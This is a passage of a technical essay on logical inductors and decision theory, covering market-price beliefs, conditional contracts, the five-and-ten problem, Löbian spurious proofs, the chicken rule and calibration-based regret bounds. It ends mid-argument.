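# Non-exploitable beliefs and good decisions for bounded agents

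## Beliefs as market prices, and how an agent could act on them

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Each probability serves as a price at which anyone may buy or sell a bet on the statement. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

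People mostly want probabilities in order to act on them. In the standard theory of choice, an agent has a probability for each outcome and a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theory assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can stand in for such agents in the models of game theory and economics. But theirs is a theory of belief, and they state that their algorithm does not make decisions. That leaves the question of whether an agent will choose well if no efficient trader can exploit its beliefs.

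### Why ordinary probability theory does not fit

You can know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss you did not see, you cannot work out the result by thinking. You have to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising your probabilities. If the output depends only on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, you can work it out by thinking, but probability theory does not specify what you should believe until you have done so.

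The trouble comes from the basic law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then it is a theorem, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who respects the law must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the reasoner must be equally sure that it is false. Either way, the reasoner cannot give φ the 10 per cent probability that most people would. The statistician I. J. Good had seen this problem by 1950. Later writers proposed applying the law only once someone has proved the implication, but that does not settle what probability φ should have before a proof is found.

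The usual defence of probability theory has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookie can guarantee a profit just by doing a calculation you haven't done. If you sell a bet on φ for 10 cents, and the bookie has computed the digit and found a 7, the bookie gains 90 cents in every logically possible case. By this standard, anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues responded by keeping the betting test but weakening the bookie.

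### Prices, traders and exploitation

The bets are on sentences in a formal language that can describe numbers and computer programs. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the reasoner assigns a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 to every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

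A deductive process is an outside procedure that reveals more and more settled sentences as the days pass. The standard example is a theorem prover that by day n has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence revealed so far true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still assign "true" to an arithmetical falsehood that the prover has not ruled out.

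A trader is a program that produces, for each day, a rule for buying and selling based on the prices up to and including that day. It must be efficient, which Garrabrant and colleagues take to mean that it runs in time polynomial in the day number n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the exact cut-off matters little; a stricter one would give inductors that need less computation but are less capable. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price leads to only a tiny change in the order. This is needed because some sentences refer to their own prices. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price under 50 cents and sold it at any other, the market could not settle at any price. If the trader's orders vary continuously,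 there is some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does nothing, and the market can settle there.

Each day, the trader's cash and shares have a total value in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits, relative to a given deductive process.

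Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader who buys one share daily. Suppose the deductive process reveals the sentence on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, and a world in which 1 + 1 is not 2 is still plausible, so the trader's worst plausible outcome is a loss of $9.50. On day 20 the deductive process rules that world out. The trader now holds 20 shares worth a dollar each, which cost $10, and is $10 ahead in every plausible world. Each later day adds another 50 cents, so the gain is $50 by day 100 and $500 by day 1,000. Because the trader's possible loss never exceeds $9.50 while its gain grows without limit, the market is not a logical inductor.

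The example also shows how fast the price must approach a dollar. Once the sentence is proved, the trader's gain is the sum, over all days, of one dollar minus that day's price. For the trader to fail, this sum must stay finite. A price of 1 − 1/n on day n rises too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A price of 1 − 1/n² is enough against this particular trader, whose total gain would stay below 1.65 dollars.

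A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the deductive process has revealed "φ or ψ", the bundle is worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 5 dollars even though neither sentence will ever be settled.

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that, for every deductive process, there is a computable reasoner that withstands all efficient traders at once. The construction goes through the list of efficient traders, adding more of them each day. It gives each trader a budget, shrinks the stakes of those further down the list, and merges them all into one large trader that exploits the market if any single efficient trader does. To find prices at which this merged trader cannot gain, the construction uses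 a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the merged trader buys only what already costs a full dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain. A computer can only approximate these prices, but closely enough that the merged trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below a dollar.

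### What the criterion guarantees

Many properties of the prices follow from the single requirement that no efficient trader exploits them. Nearly all the arguments work by constructing an efficient trader who would exploit the prices if they lacked a given property.

The price of each sentence converges, because if it fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high, making at least 20 cents per share each time. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the consistent ways of completing the theory, so theorems end up at $1, refutable sentences end up at $0, and the limiting prices of mutually exclusive sentences add up to the limiting price of their disjunction.

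Believing every theorem in the end is not much on its own, since a procedure that priced everything at zero, and switched a sentence to one on seeing its proof, would do the same. Logical inductors can also assign high prices to theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each particular n, one can prove that the output on n is 0, 1 or 2 only by running the program, and the running time may grow enormously with n. These claims are still easy to write down, one for each day, and a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n tends to 1, however far off the proof is. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list. The inductor's prices also come to respect logical relations early, so its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" soon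 sum to about 1, well before it can determine which is true.

Where there is no pattern to find, prices tend to match frequencies. If very late digits of π really are unpredictable to efficient methods, the price of "this late digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Prices are also calibrated in the following sense. Suppose an efficiently listable sequence of decidable sentences is priced one sentence per day, and consider the days on which the current sentence costs about 80 cents. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. It may not converge, and when truth comes in ever longer runs, a good reasoner can look badly calibrated for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues get a firmer result, with average error tending to zero, for cases in which the reasoner can learn the outcome of each prediction before making the next. Many repeated decisions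 are like that, so this version is more useful for an agent.

An agent that consults its own beliefs will also have to reason about them, and the continuity requirement matters here. Consider, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents, and they get so close that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it. More generally, the error in the inductor's beliefs about its current prices vanishes over time.

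All of these results hold in the limit, and no theorem bounds how long an inductor takes to get within a given distance of it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as uncomputable and the running time as abysmal, and call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, and the same is true for any finite number of days, even the first billion. This matters more for decisions than for mathematics, because a mathematician may be content to be right eventually, but an agent has to choose on a particular day, and the criterion guarantees nothing about that day. At best, the criterion can support claims about a long run of choices. It also gives no guidance on which calculations are worth running before a choice, which some writers treat as a decision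 in its own right.

### Bets that lapse

To compare actions, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. The natural place to look is conditional probability, which Garrabrant and colleagues define as a ratio of prices. Write A for the sentence "the agent takes action a" and φ for "the outcome is good". Then

P_n(φ | A) = P_n(φ and A) / P_n(A).

"Logical Induction" defines the conditional probability of φ given A as the price of "φ and A" divided by the price of A, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor's early prices may not yet reflect that "φ and A" cannot be more likely than A. For example, if the inductor prices "φ and A" at 12 cents and A at 1 cent on day 17, the uncapped ratio is 1,200 per cent.

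The ratio is more than a definition, because a trader can bet on it with ordinary shares. Call it q. The trader buys one share of "φ and A" and sells q shares of A. The purchase costs P_n(φ and A), the sale brings in q times P_n(A), and these are the same amount, so the deal is free on the day. This bundle is a conditional contract. Suppose A costs 40 cents and "φ and A" costs 30 cents, so that q is 0.75:

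| What happens | Share of "φ and A" bought | 0.75 shares of A sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the action and the outcome is good | +1.00 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| The agent takes the action and the outcome is not good | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| The agent does not take the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the trader has bet on a good outcome at 75 cents, and the bet lapses if the agent does something else. A trader who thinks 75 cents is too high takes the other side by selling a share of "φ and A" and buying 0.75 shares of A.

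Trading rules have to be continuous, but the ratio is unstable as the price of A nears zero. A trader can avoid this problem by multiplying the size of both trades by the price of A. In the example, the trader would buy 0.40 shares of "φ and A" and sell 0.30 shares of A, with results of +0.10, −0.30 and 0. The odds are unchanged, but the stake shrinks as the action becomes less likely. The full-sized contract is still available on days when the price of A is above some fixed threshold.

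As long as the agent keeps taking the action, trading in these contracts corrects mistakes just as trading in ordinary shares does. If the price given A stays at 75 cents but the outcome is good only half the time, a trader who sells the contract gains 75 cents half the time and loses 25 cents the other half. The trader's average profit is 25 cents per sale, so the price cannot stay at 75 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that the prices conditional on a fixed sentence A themselves form a logical inductor for the theory that has A as an extra axiom.

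### The simplest agent

Outcomes are rarely just good or bad, so the agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Let U be its utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compute expectations from prices by dividing that range into k equal steps and averaging the prices of the k sentences "U is greater than 0", "U is greater than 1/k", and so on up to "U is greater than (k−1)/k". With four steps and prices of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the expectation is 2.6 divided by 4, or 0.65. This matches the expected value of a utility that is 0 with probability 0.1, one half with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. Using conditional prices instead gives the conditional expectation, which is the expected utility supposing the agent takes a given action.

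The simplest agent built on a logical inductor then does the following on each day n.

1. It runs the inductor to get the day's prices.
2. For each action a open to it, it reads off the conditional expectation of U given that it takes a.
3. It takes the action for which that figure is highest.

The agent is a computer program, so "the agent takes action a on day n" is a sentence about a program's output, and the inductor prices it like any other sentence. If the payoff is also a program's output, the deductive process will eventually reveal both the agent's action and its payoff.

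Consider an agent that must say each day whether some very late digit of π is a 7, and gets utility 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the inductor predicts that the agent will answer "yes" with probability 30 per cent and "no" with probability 70 per cent, and prices "the agent answers yes and is right" at 3 cents and "the agent answers no and is right" at 63 cents. The agent's expected utility is then 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 conditional on "yes" and 0.63/0.70 = 0.9 conditional on "no". The agent therefore answers "no", and if late digits are as unpredictable as they seem, no efficient agent could do better.

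When A has a price of zero, the ratio is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1, which is convenient for their proofs. An agent that used this convention would assign the highest possible utility to every action priced at zero, and so would choose such an action. The theory of belief doesn't settle what the agent should do in that case, so whoever specifies the agent has to decide.

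The digit game also suits this agent, because what the inductor knows about π applies to both answers, whichever one the agent gives. The agent can fail in other games, because the contract that would correct a wrong estimate for an action is void whenever the agent doesn't take that action.

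## Why traders never correct beliefs about actions not taken

Offer the agent a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, used this choice, known as the five-and-ten problem, to show that non-exploitable beliefs do not guarantee even an easy decision. On day n the agent outputs a number A_n, either 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of that number:

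U_n = A_n / 10.

The five is therefore worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent is the simple one already described, with ties going to the ten:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

The game involves no chance and no other player, and the payoff is one line of code. Even so, using a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that the agent eventually takes the ten every day. Garrabrant describes one with which it eventually takes the five every day.

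### A trader that never has to pay

Garrabrant builds the bad inductor with nearly the same construction as the 2016 paper, but includes a trader that starts with most of the money. The definition of a logical inductor allows this because it puts no condition on how much money each trader starts with.

The wealthy trader deals in conditional contracts, one on each bill. Each contract pays the agent's utility in dollars if the agent takes that bill, and otherwise refunds the buyer. The wealthy trader keeps the contract on the five at 50 cents, its true value, and keeps the contract on the ten close to zero by selling it to anyone who wants it.

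Suppose, for illustration, that the wealthy trader has $10,000. The other traders enter the market a few at a time, with $50 between them on day 1, $75 on day 2, and so on towards a total of $100. They have all worked out that the ten is worth a full dollar, and they bet everything on it. If they have m dollars between them and the price is q dollars, they can buy m/q contracts. The wealthy trader could lose 1 − q on each contract, so it can cover 10,000/(1 − q) of them. Supply and demand match when q = m/(10,000 + m), which is the others' share of all the money in the market.

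| Day | Others' money | Price of the contract on the ten | Price of the contract on the five | Agent takes | Wealthy trader's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 0.50 cents | 50 cents | 5 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $75.00 | 0.74 cents | 50 cents | 5 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $87.50 | 0.87 cents | 50 cents | 5 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $100.00 | 0.99 cents | 50 cents | 5 | $10,000 |

On day 1 the others buy 10,050 contracts on the ten. If the agent took the ten, the wealthy trader would lose its whole $10,000. But the agent compares 0.5 with 0.005 and takes the five, so all 10,050 contracts lapse and the buyers get their $50 back. The contracts on the five pay exactly what they cost. On day 2 the wealthy trader still has $10,000 and does the same again.

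Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process reveals the agent's choice and its utility before the next day's trading, so the trader's money is available again. If that takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a sparser sequence of days, and the agent chooses wrongly on those days.

The price of the contract on the ten can reach 50 cents only if the other traders have as much money as the wealthy trader, and they have no way of getting it. They are right about the ten but earn nothing from being right. The construction also keeps the combined gain of all traders below a dollar over all time, so if the wealthy trader breaks even, the others together gain less than a dollar.

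The wealthy trader does have to estimate the value of the five accurately. If it pushed that contract up to 90 cents, it would lose 40 cents on each one it bought, every day, until it had no money left. But its estimate for the ten only has to be low enough that the agent doesn't take the ten. The gap in value between the bills hardly matters. If the five were worth 0.01 and the ten still worth 1, a trader with more than 99 times the others' money could keep the contract on the ten below a cent, and the agent would keep choosing a hundredth of what it could have.

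### What a wrong ratio costs

A logical inductor can get this wrong even though it is easy to prove that taking the ten gives utility 1. For each day, "if the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1" is a theorem, and an efficient program can list these theorems, so the inductor's prices for them tend to a dollar. But the sentence is also true whenever the agent doesn't take the ten, since logic counts an "if" sentence with a false condition as true. An inductor that is nearly certain the agent will take the five can be nearly certain of the sentence for that reason alone, and still have any conditional expectation for the ten.

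The conditional expectation is a ratio of prices, and these prices must be tiny when the agent always takes the five. Otherwise, a trader could sell a share of "the agent takes the ten" every day and keep the money. To limit that trader's total profit, the prices must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Suppose the price on day n is 1/n² dollars, so that on day 1,000 it is a millionth of a dollar. If a share of "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 1" costs a hundredth of that, the ratio is 1 per cent. It should be 100 per cent, because the two sentences are either both true or both false.

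A trader that spots the mistake can buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one, which brings in about a millionth of a dollar. But until the deductive process settles the matter, there may be a plausible world in which the sold share pays a dollar and the bought share pays nothing, so the trader must put up almost a dollar of its own for each pair. Even if it puts all its money into such trades every day from day 10 onwards, and earns the full 1/n² per dollar at risk on each day n, its money never grows by more than a ninth in total. Because this gain is bounded, it doesn't count as exploitation, and the inductor can keep its wrong ratio forever.

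The price of "the agent takes the ten" must stay above zero, because under the convention that Garrabrant and colleagues use for a price of zero, the agent would take the ten. Keeping the price at 1/n² on day n is cheap, since the wealthy trader spends less than 11 cents in total if it buys one worthless share a day at that price from day 10 on.

### Why non-dogmatism does not help

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, a logical inductor's limiting price for it is above zero. This property, which they call non-dogmatism, looks like a safeguard here. The proof uses a trader with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price drops below 25 cents, and so on, always spending half of what it has left. If the price went to zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares with its dollar.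 Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all those shares pay out.

That last step fails for "the agent takes the ten on day 7". The agent takes the five on day 7, and the deductive process soon reveals this, leaving no plausible world in which the shares pay out. The price correctly goes to zero. The same thing happens with a new sentence on day 8 and every day after. The theorem may still apply to "the agent takes the ten on some day", if the axioms can't refute it. But that sentence can keep a positive price while the prices of the daily sentences shrink towards zero, and the agent consults only the price for today.

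Prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added, but this theorem similarly fails to help. If the sentence is "the agent takes the ten on day 7" and the agent doesn't take it, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Once the deductive process has revealed the agent's real choice, no plausible worlds remain in which to count a trader's winnings, so no trader can exploit the conditional prices, whatever they are. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't constrain what the agent believes about taking the ten.

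### Some inductors, not all

Garrabrant claims only that there is a logical inductor that makes the agent take the five. If the same fortune goes to a trader that keeps the contract on the ten at a dollar and the contract on the five at 50 cents, the agent takes the ten every day. That trader also breaks even and the result is also a logical inductor, so the criterion alone does not determine which bill the agent takes. Garrabrant sketches the construction in a forum post, without a full proof, but it relies on the market-making method that the 2016 paper proves correct. In the comments, Sam Eisenstat adds that a logical inductor will handle this particular game if it also respects propositional logic and gives everything already proved a probability of 1.

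Another commenter, William_S, asked whether the rich trader is typical of the problem or only one way it can arise. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people often consider something like a worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expects problems found that way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but he calls this a difficult question. The construction rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an inductor would go wrong if no trader were deliberately made rich.

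William_S also suggested a repair, which was to bring in traders before each decision with enough money to bet on every action, so that the market gives each action at least some small probability ε. This was meant to make the problematic trader lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that the trader's bets are conditional contracts, which are void if the agent doesn't take the action. The trader therefore can't lose money unless the agent sometimes takes the ten, even if the market gives that action positive probability.

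Suppose the new traders keep the price of "the agent takes the ten" at 5 cents. The wealthy trader then keeps "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 1" at a twentieth of a cent, so the ratio of the two prices is again 1 per cent and the agent again takes the five. The new traders lose 5 cents on every share they buy. If their money never ran out, whoever sells to them would gain 5 cents a day without limit, and the market would no longer be a logical inductor.

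Even a well-founded doubt about what the agent will do may not give it sensible expectations about the actions it doesn't take. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of an agent that is confident it will go left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would then mean that it had gone insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects a bad result from going right and always goes left, even if the path on the right is good.

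### Spurious proofs

People noticed this failure before logical inductors, in agents that act on proofs instead of probabilities. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it will choose the $5. It knows that it always takes the most money, so on that supposition the $5 must be more than the $10, and therefore it should choose the $5. The corresponding argument in a formal agent contains no error, although this informal version sounds like a silly mistake.

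*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own source code and that of its world, and can take either $5 or $10. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. You would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

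The reason it does find one is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. It is about formal systems, such as Peano arithmetic, that can express statements about their own proofs. If the system proves "if S is provable, then S", it proves S. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□S → S) → □S.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. He showed that a consistent system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can also prove S. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system's proofs will accept that statement for every S.

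Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search, if it runs long enough, turns up a proof that ranks the five above the ten, and the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S has a false condition and is true as well.
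5. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the two source codes, so the system can carry them out, and it proves "if S is provable, then S".
6. By Löb's theorem the system proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The resulting spurious proof is valid and S is true, but S is a terrible guide to what would happen if the agent took the ten. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "spurious counterfactual" for the more general problem, which also appears outside proof-based agents, of a false belief about an action that survives because it keeps the agent from taking that action. Garrabrant regards spurious counterfactuals in proof-based agents and the rich trader's prices as the same phenomenon. The beliefs survive in different ways, though, since not taking the ten makes the proof-based agent's "if" sentence true, while in the trader's case it cancels the bets that would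 have shown the price to be wrong.

This agent is biased because it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. Other agents look for any proof about what each action yields and compare the results. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that these can fail too if they know enough about the order of their own search. An agent that takes the five can prove, for any amount, that the ten yields that amount, so the outcome depends on which proof it finds first. The Löbian argument works if the agent knows that its search would reach "the ten yields $0" before any other claim about the ten. Without that kind of knowledge, the argument fails. If it always worked, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

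Looking for short proofs first helps in the simple game, where the honest proofs are very short, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* explains why it is not reliable. Suppose the world runs a long, complicated calculation before paying out for the better action. An honest proof has to work through that calculation, so it grows as the calculation does. A spurious proof stays about the same length because it depends only on the agent not taking that action. If the calculation ends by paying nothing, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

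An agent with limited time can still reach the Löbian proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. The same mechanism can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a bounded version to a program that cooperates with a copy of itself if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the copy will cooperate. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes the proved claim true. By the bounded theorem, the proof exists once the limit is large enough, so both copies cooperate.

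### The chicken rule

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2011) reports Vladimir Nesov's way to block the bad proofs. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. In the version of the chicken rule for agents with probabilities, the agent takes any action it is nearly certain it won't take.

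To see how the rule works, go back to the sentence S and suppose again that it is provable. Then "if the agent takes the ten it gets $0" is provable. So is "if the agent takes the ten it gets $10", because that is how the world's code works. Since the agent can't get both amounts, the two together prove that it doesn't take the ten. The agent finds this proof at its first check and takes the ten. It gets $10, and S is false. The argument used to run from "S is provable" to "S is true", and now it runs from "S is provable" to "S is false". Step 5 fails, so Löb's theorem has nothing to work with. (If the agent has a length limit on its proofs, the first check has to allow slightly longer ones than the search for payoffs, so that it catches the combined proof.)

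Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out the threat. If it did, it would be taking an action that arithmetic had proved it doesn't take, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So the check finds no such proof, and the agent goes on to the genuine proofs and takes the ten.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his class of simple agents that know their own search order, playing chicken is the only strategy that guarantees the best action. In his version of chicken, the agent starts its search by looking, for each action, for a proof that the action yields the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove that the ten yields the highest payoff, and so it would take the ten. This is again a contradiction, so the agent never finds a proof that it won't take the ten. His result covers only agents that reason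 by proof alone, and he finds the rule unsatisfactory even for them, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself.

Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty might offer a better solution. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) called it plausible that such a theory would shed some light on the problem, but noted that no satisfactory one existed. The difficulty was that an agent certain of its own choice gives every other action a probability of zero, so the expectation conditional on any of those actions is zero divided by zero. A logical inductor can avoid this because its price for "the agent takes the ten" can stay slightly above zero on every day. The conditional expectation for the ten is then defined, but in Garrabrant's example the richest trader can set it to any value.

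The chicken rule also works differently with prices than with proofs. An agent that uses proofs only has to threaten to take the ten, but one that uses prices has to take it now and then, because the rich trader loses money only on days when the agent does so. This turns the rule into a form of forced exploration.

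## The view that non-exploitable beliefs are enough

Forced exploration makes an agent take actions that it expects to be bad, so avoiding it would be better. An agent can avoid it for a large class of decisions, where accurate forecasts are all it needs. The five-and-ten problem lies outside that class, and people who think non-exploitable beliefs are enough have to argue that it is not a real counterexample.

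### When calibrated forecasts leave no regret

Suppose you decide each morning whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 0.6 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so you should take it when the chance of rain is above 40 per cent. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes such tasks in general with a set of actions, a set of states, and a payoff rule U(a, θ) for action a in state θ. You know the rule, the forecast is only about the state, and your choice doesn't affect the weather.

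Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses. If you take the action that looks best under calibrated forecasts, no other rule for choosing actions from those forecasts would have done better.

1. Take all the days on which the forecast was p. It rained on a share p of them.
2. Your choice doesn't affect the weather, so on those days any action a would have earned p·U(a, rain) + (1 − p)·U(a, dry) on average, whether or not you took it.
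3. This is exactly the expected payoff of a under the forecast, and you took the action for which it was highest. No other action would have earned more on those days.
4. The same is true for every value of p, and so for all the days together.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has swap regret in any decision task. You have swap regret if you could have earned more by replacing one of your actions with another every time you took it. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) credits the link between calibration and swap regret to a 1997 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who showed a year later that a forecaster can achieve calibration even if an adversary picks the states being forecast.

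To show the converse, consider a task in which you name a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry. If you trust a forecast of p, your best answer is p. If it rains on a share q of the days with that forecast, naming q instead would have reduced your average daily loss by (p − q)². So anyone who trusts a miscalibrated forecast does worse in this task than they could have.

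A single task may not reveal the error, however. Suppose the forecaster does badly over 20 days and you take the umbrella on all of them:

| Forecast of rain | Number of days | Days with rain | Earned with umbrella | Earned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

You earn 12. Leaving the umbrella at home every day would have earned 10, so you have no swap regret. But you would have earned 16 by leaving it at home on the 50 per cent days and taking it on the others. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses this stricter comparison, in which the alternative action may depend on the forecast. The proof above also covers this comparison, so calibrated forecasts would have ruled out this loss.

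The forecasts need not be perfect. Taking the umbrella is the best choice for any forecast from 40 to 100 per cent, and any average of forecasts in that range is also in it. If your average forecast on umbrella days matches the share of those days when it rained, that share is at least 40 per cent, and you would not have gained by leaving the umbrella at home on all of them. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) uses this step to show that an agent's calibration error limits its swap regret. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves a similar limit, which grows in proportion to the error and to the number of actions.

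The regret can take a very long time to become small. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, the total calibration error of the best methods then known grew like T^(2/3) over T days. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million days, or 0.01 per day. For forecasts of d quantities at once, the exponent was 2d/(2d + 1), so with ten quantities the error after a million days would still be about 0.5 per day.

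This argument also applies to logical inductors. Their prices match frequencies in the long run if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. The match is only approximate, so the proof has to group days with nearly equal prices, but the regret per day still shrinks towards zero. An agent that takes the chance of each state from a logical inductor's prices, and calculates its payoffs from a known rule, will eventually do as well on average as any fixed rule for using those prices.

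### The step that fails for the two bills

Step 2 of the proof specifies what each action would have earned, including the actions you didn't take. The simple agent in the five-and-ten problem can't rely on this step, because it gets its expected utility conditional on each action directly from the inductor, instead of forecasting a state and then applying a payoff rule. It learns what the five pays on the days when it takes the five, but it never gets to check its estimate for the ten. That estimate is calibrated only in the trivial sense that no observation has contradicted it.

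Treating the agent's utility as the state doesn't repair the proof. The utility is 0.5 every day, and the inductor forecasts it perfectly. But the regret calculation keeps the state fixed when it swaps the action, so it assigns the ten a utility of 0.5 as well. The agent has no regret by this measure, even though every day it gets half of what it could have.

The simple agent can fail even when its choice has no effect on the state. Suppose it can take the five, worth 0.5, or open a box that pays 1 unless some late digit of π is a 7. The deductive process reveals the digit whatever the agent does, so the price of "the digit is not a 7" settles near 90 cents. A rich trader can still keep the price of "the agent opens the box and the digit is not a 7" at a hundredth of the price of "the agent opens the box", as if opening the box changed the digit. As long as the agent leaves the box closed,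 both contracts pay nothing, so this mispricing goes unpunished. An agent that used the unconditional price of 90 cents would open the box. The calibration theorem supports using that price, but only where the choice doesn't affect the state.

### Is the approximation to blame?

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests that the five-and-ten failure comes from the approximation and that the ideal behind it is sound. The ideal is an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The device can also tell whether a sentence has a proof, because you can ask it about a program that searches for a proof and stops if it finds one. The commenter points out that an agent with this device doesn't need the chicken rule.

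The agent can ask about the highest payoff first. It asks the oracle whether there is a proof of "if I take the five, my utility is 1". The oracle answers no, because if there were such a proof, the agent would take the five and get 0.5, and arithmetic would have proved something false. The agent then asks the same about the ten, and the oracle answers yes, because the statement follows from the game's code. The agent takes the ten without asking whether the ten pays nothing. The order of the questions replaces the chicken rule, as it does in Benson-Tilsen's version. Because the oracle has no length limit, the length of the proof about the ten doesn't matter.

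Eisenstat agrees that ideas about provability can solve the problem and fit naturally with logical induction. His fix is an inductor whose prices exactly respect propositional logic each day, with everything already proved priced at a dollar.

Here is why that is enough. If the agent takes the ten, either its utility is 1 or it isn't, so

P_n(ten) = P_n(ten and utility 1) + P_n(ten and utility not 1).

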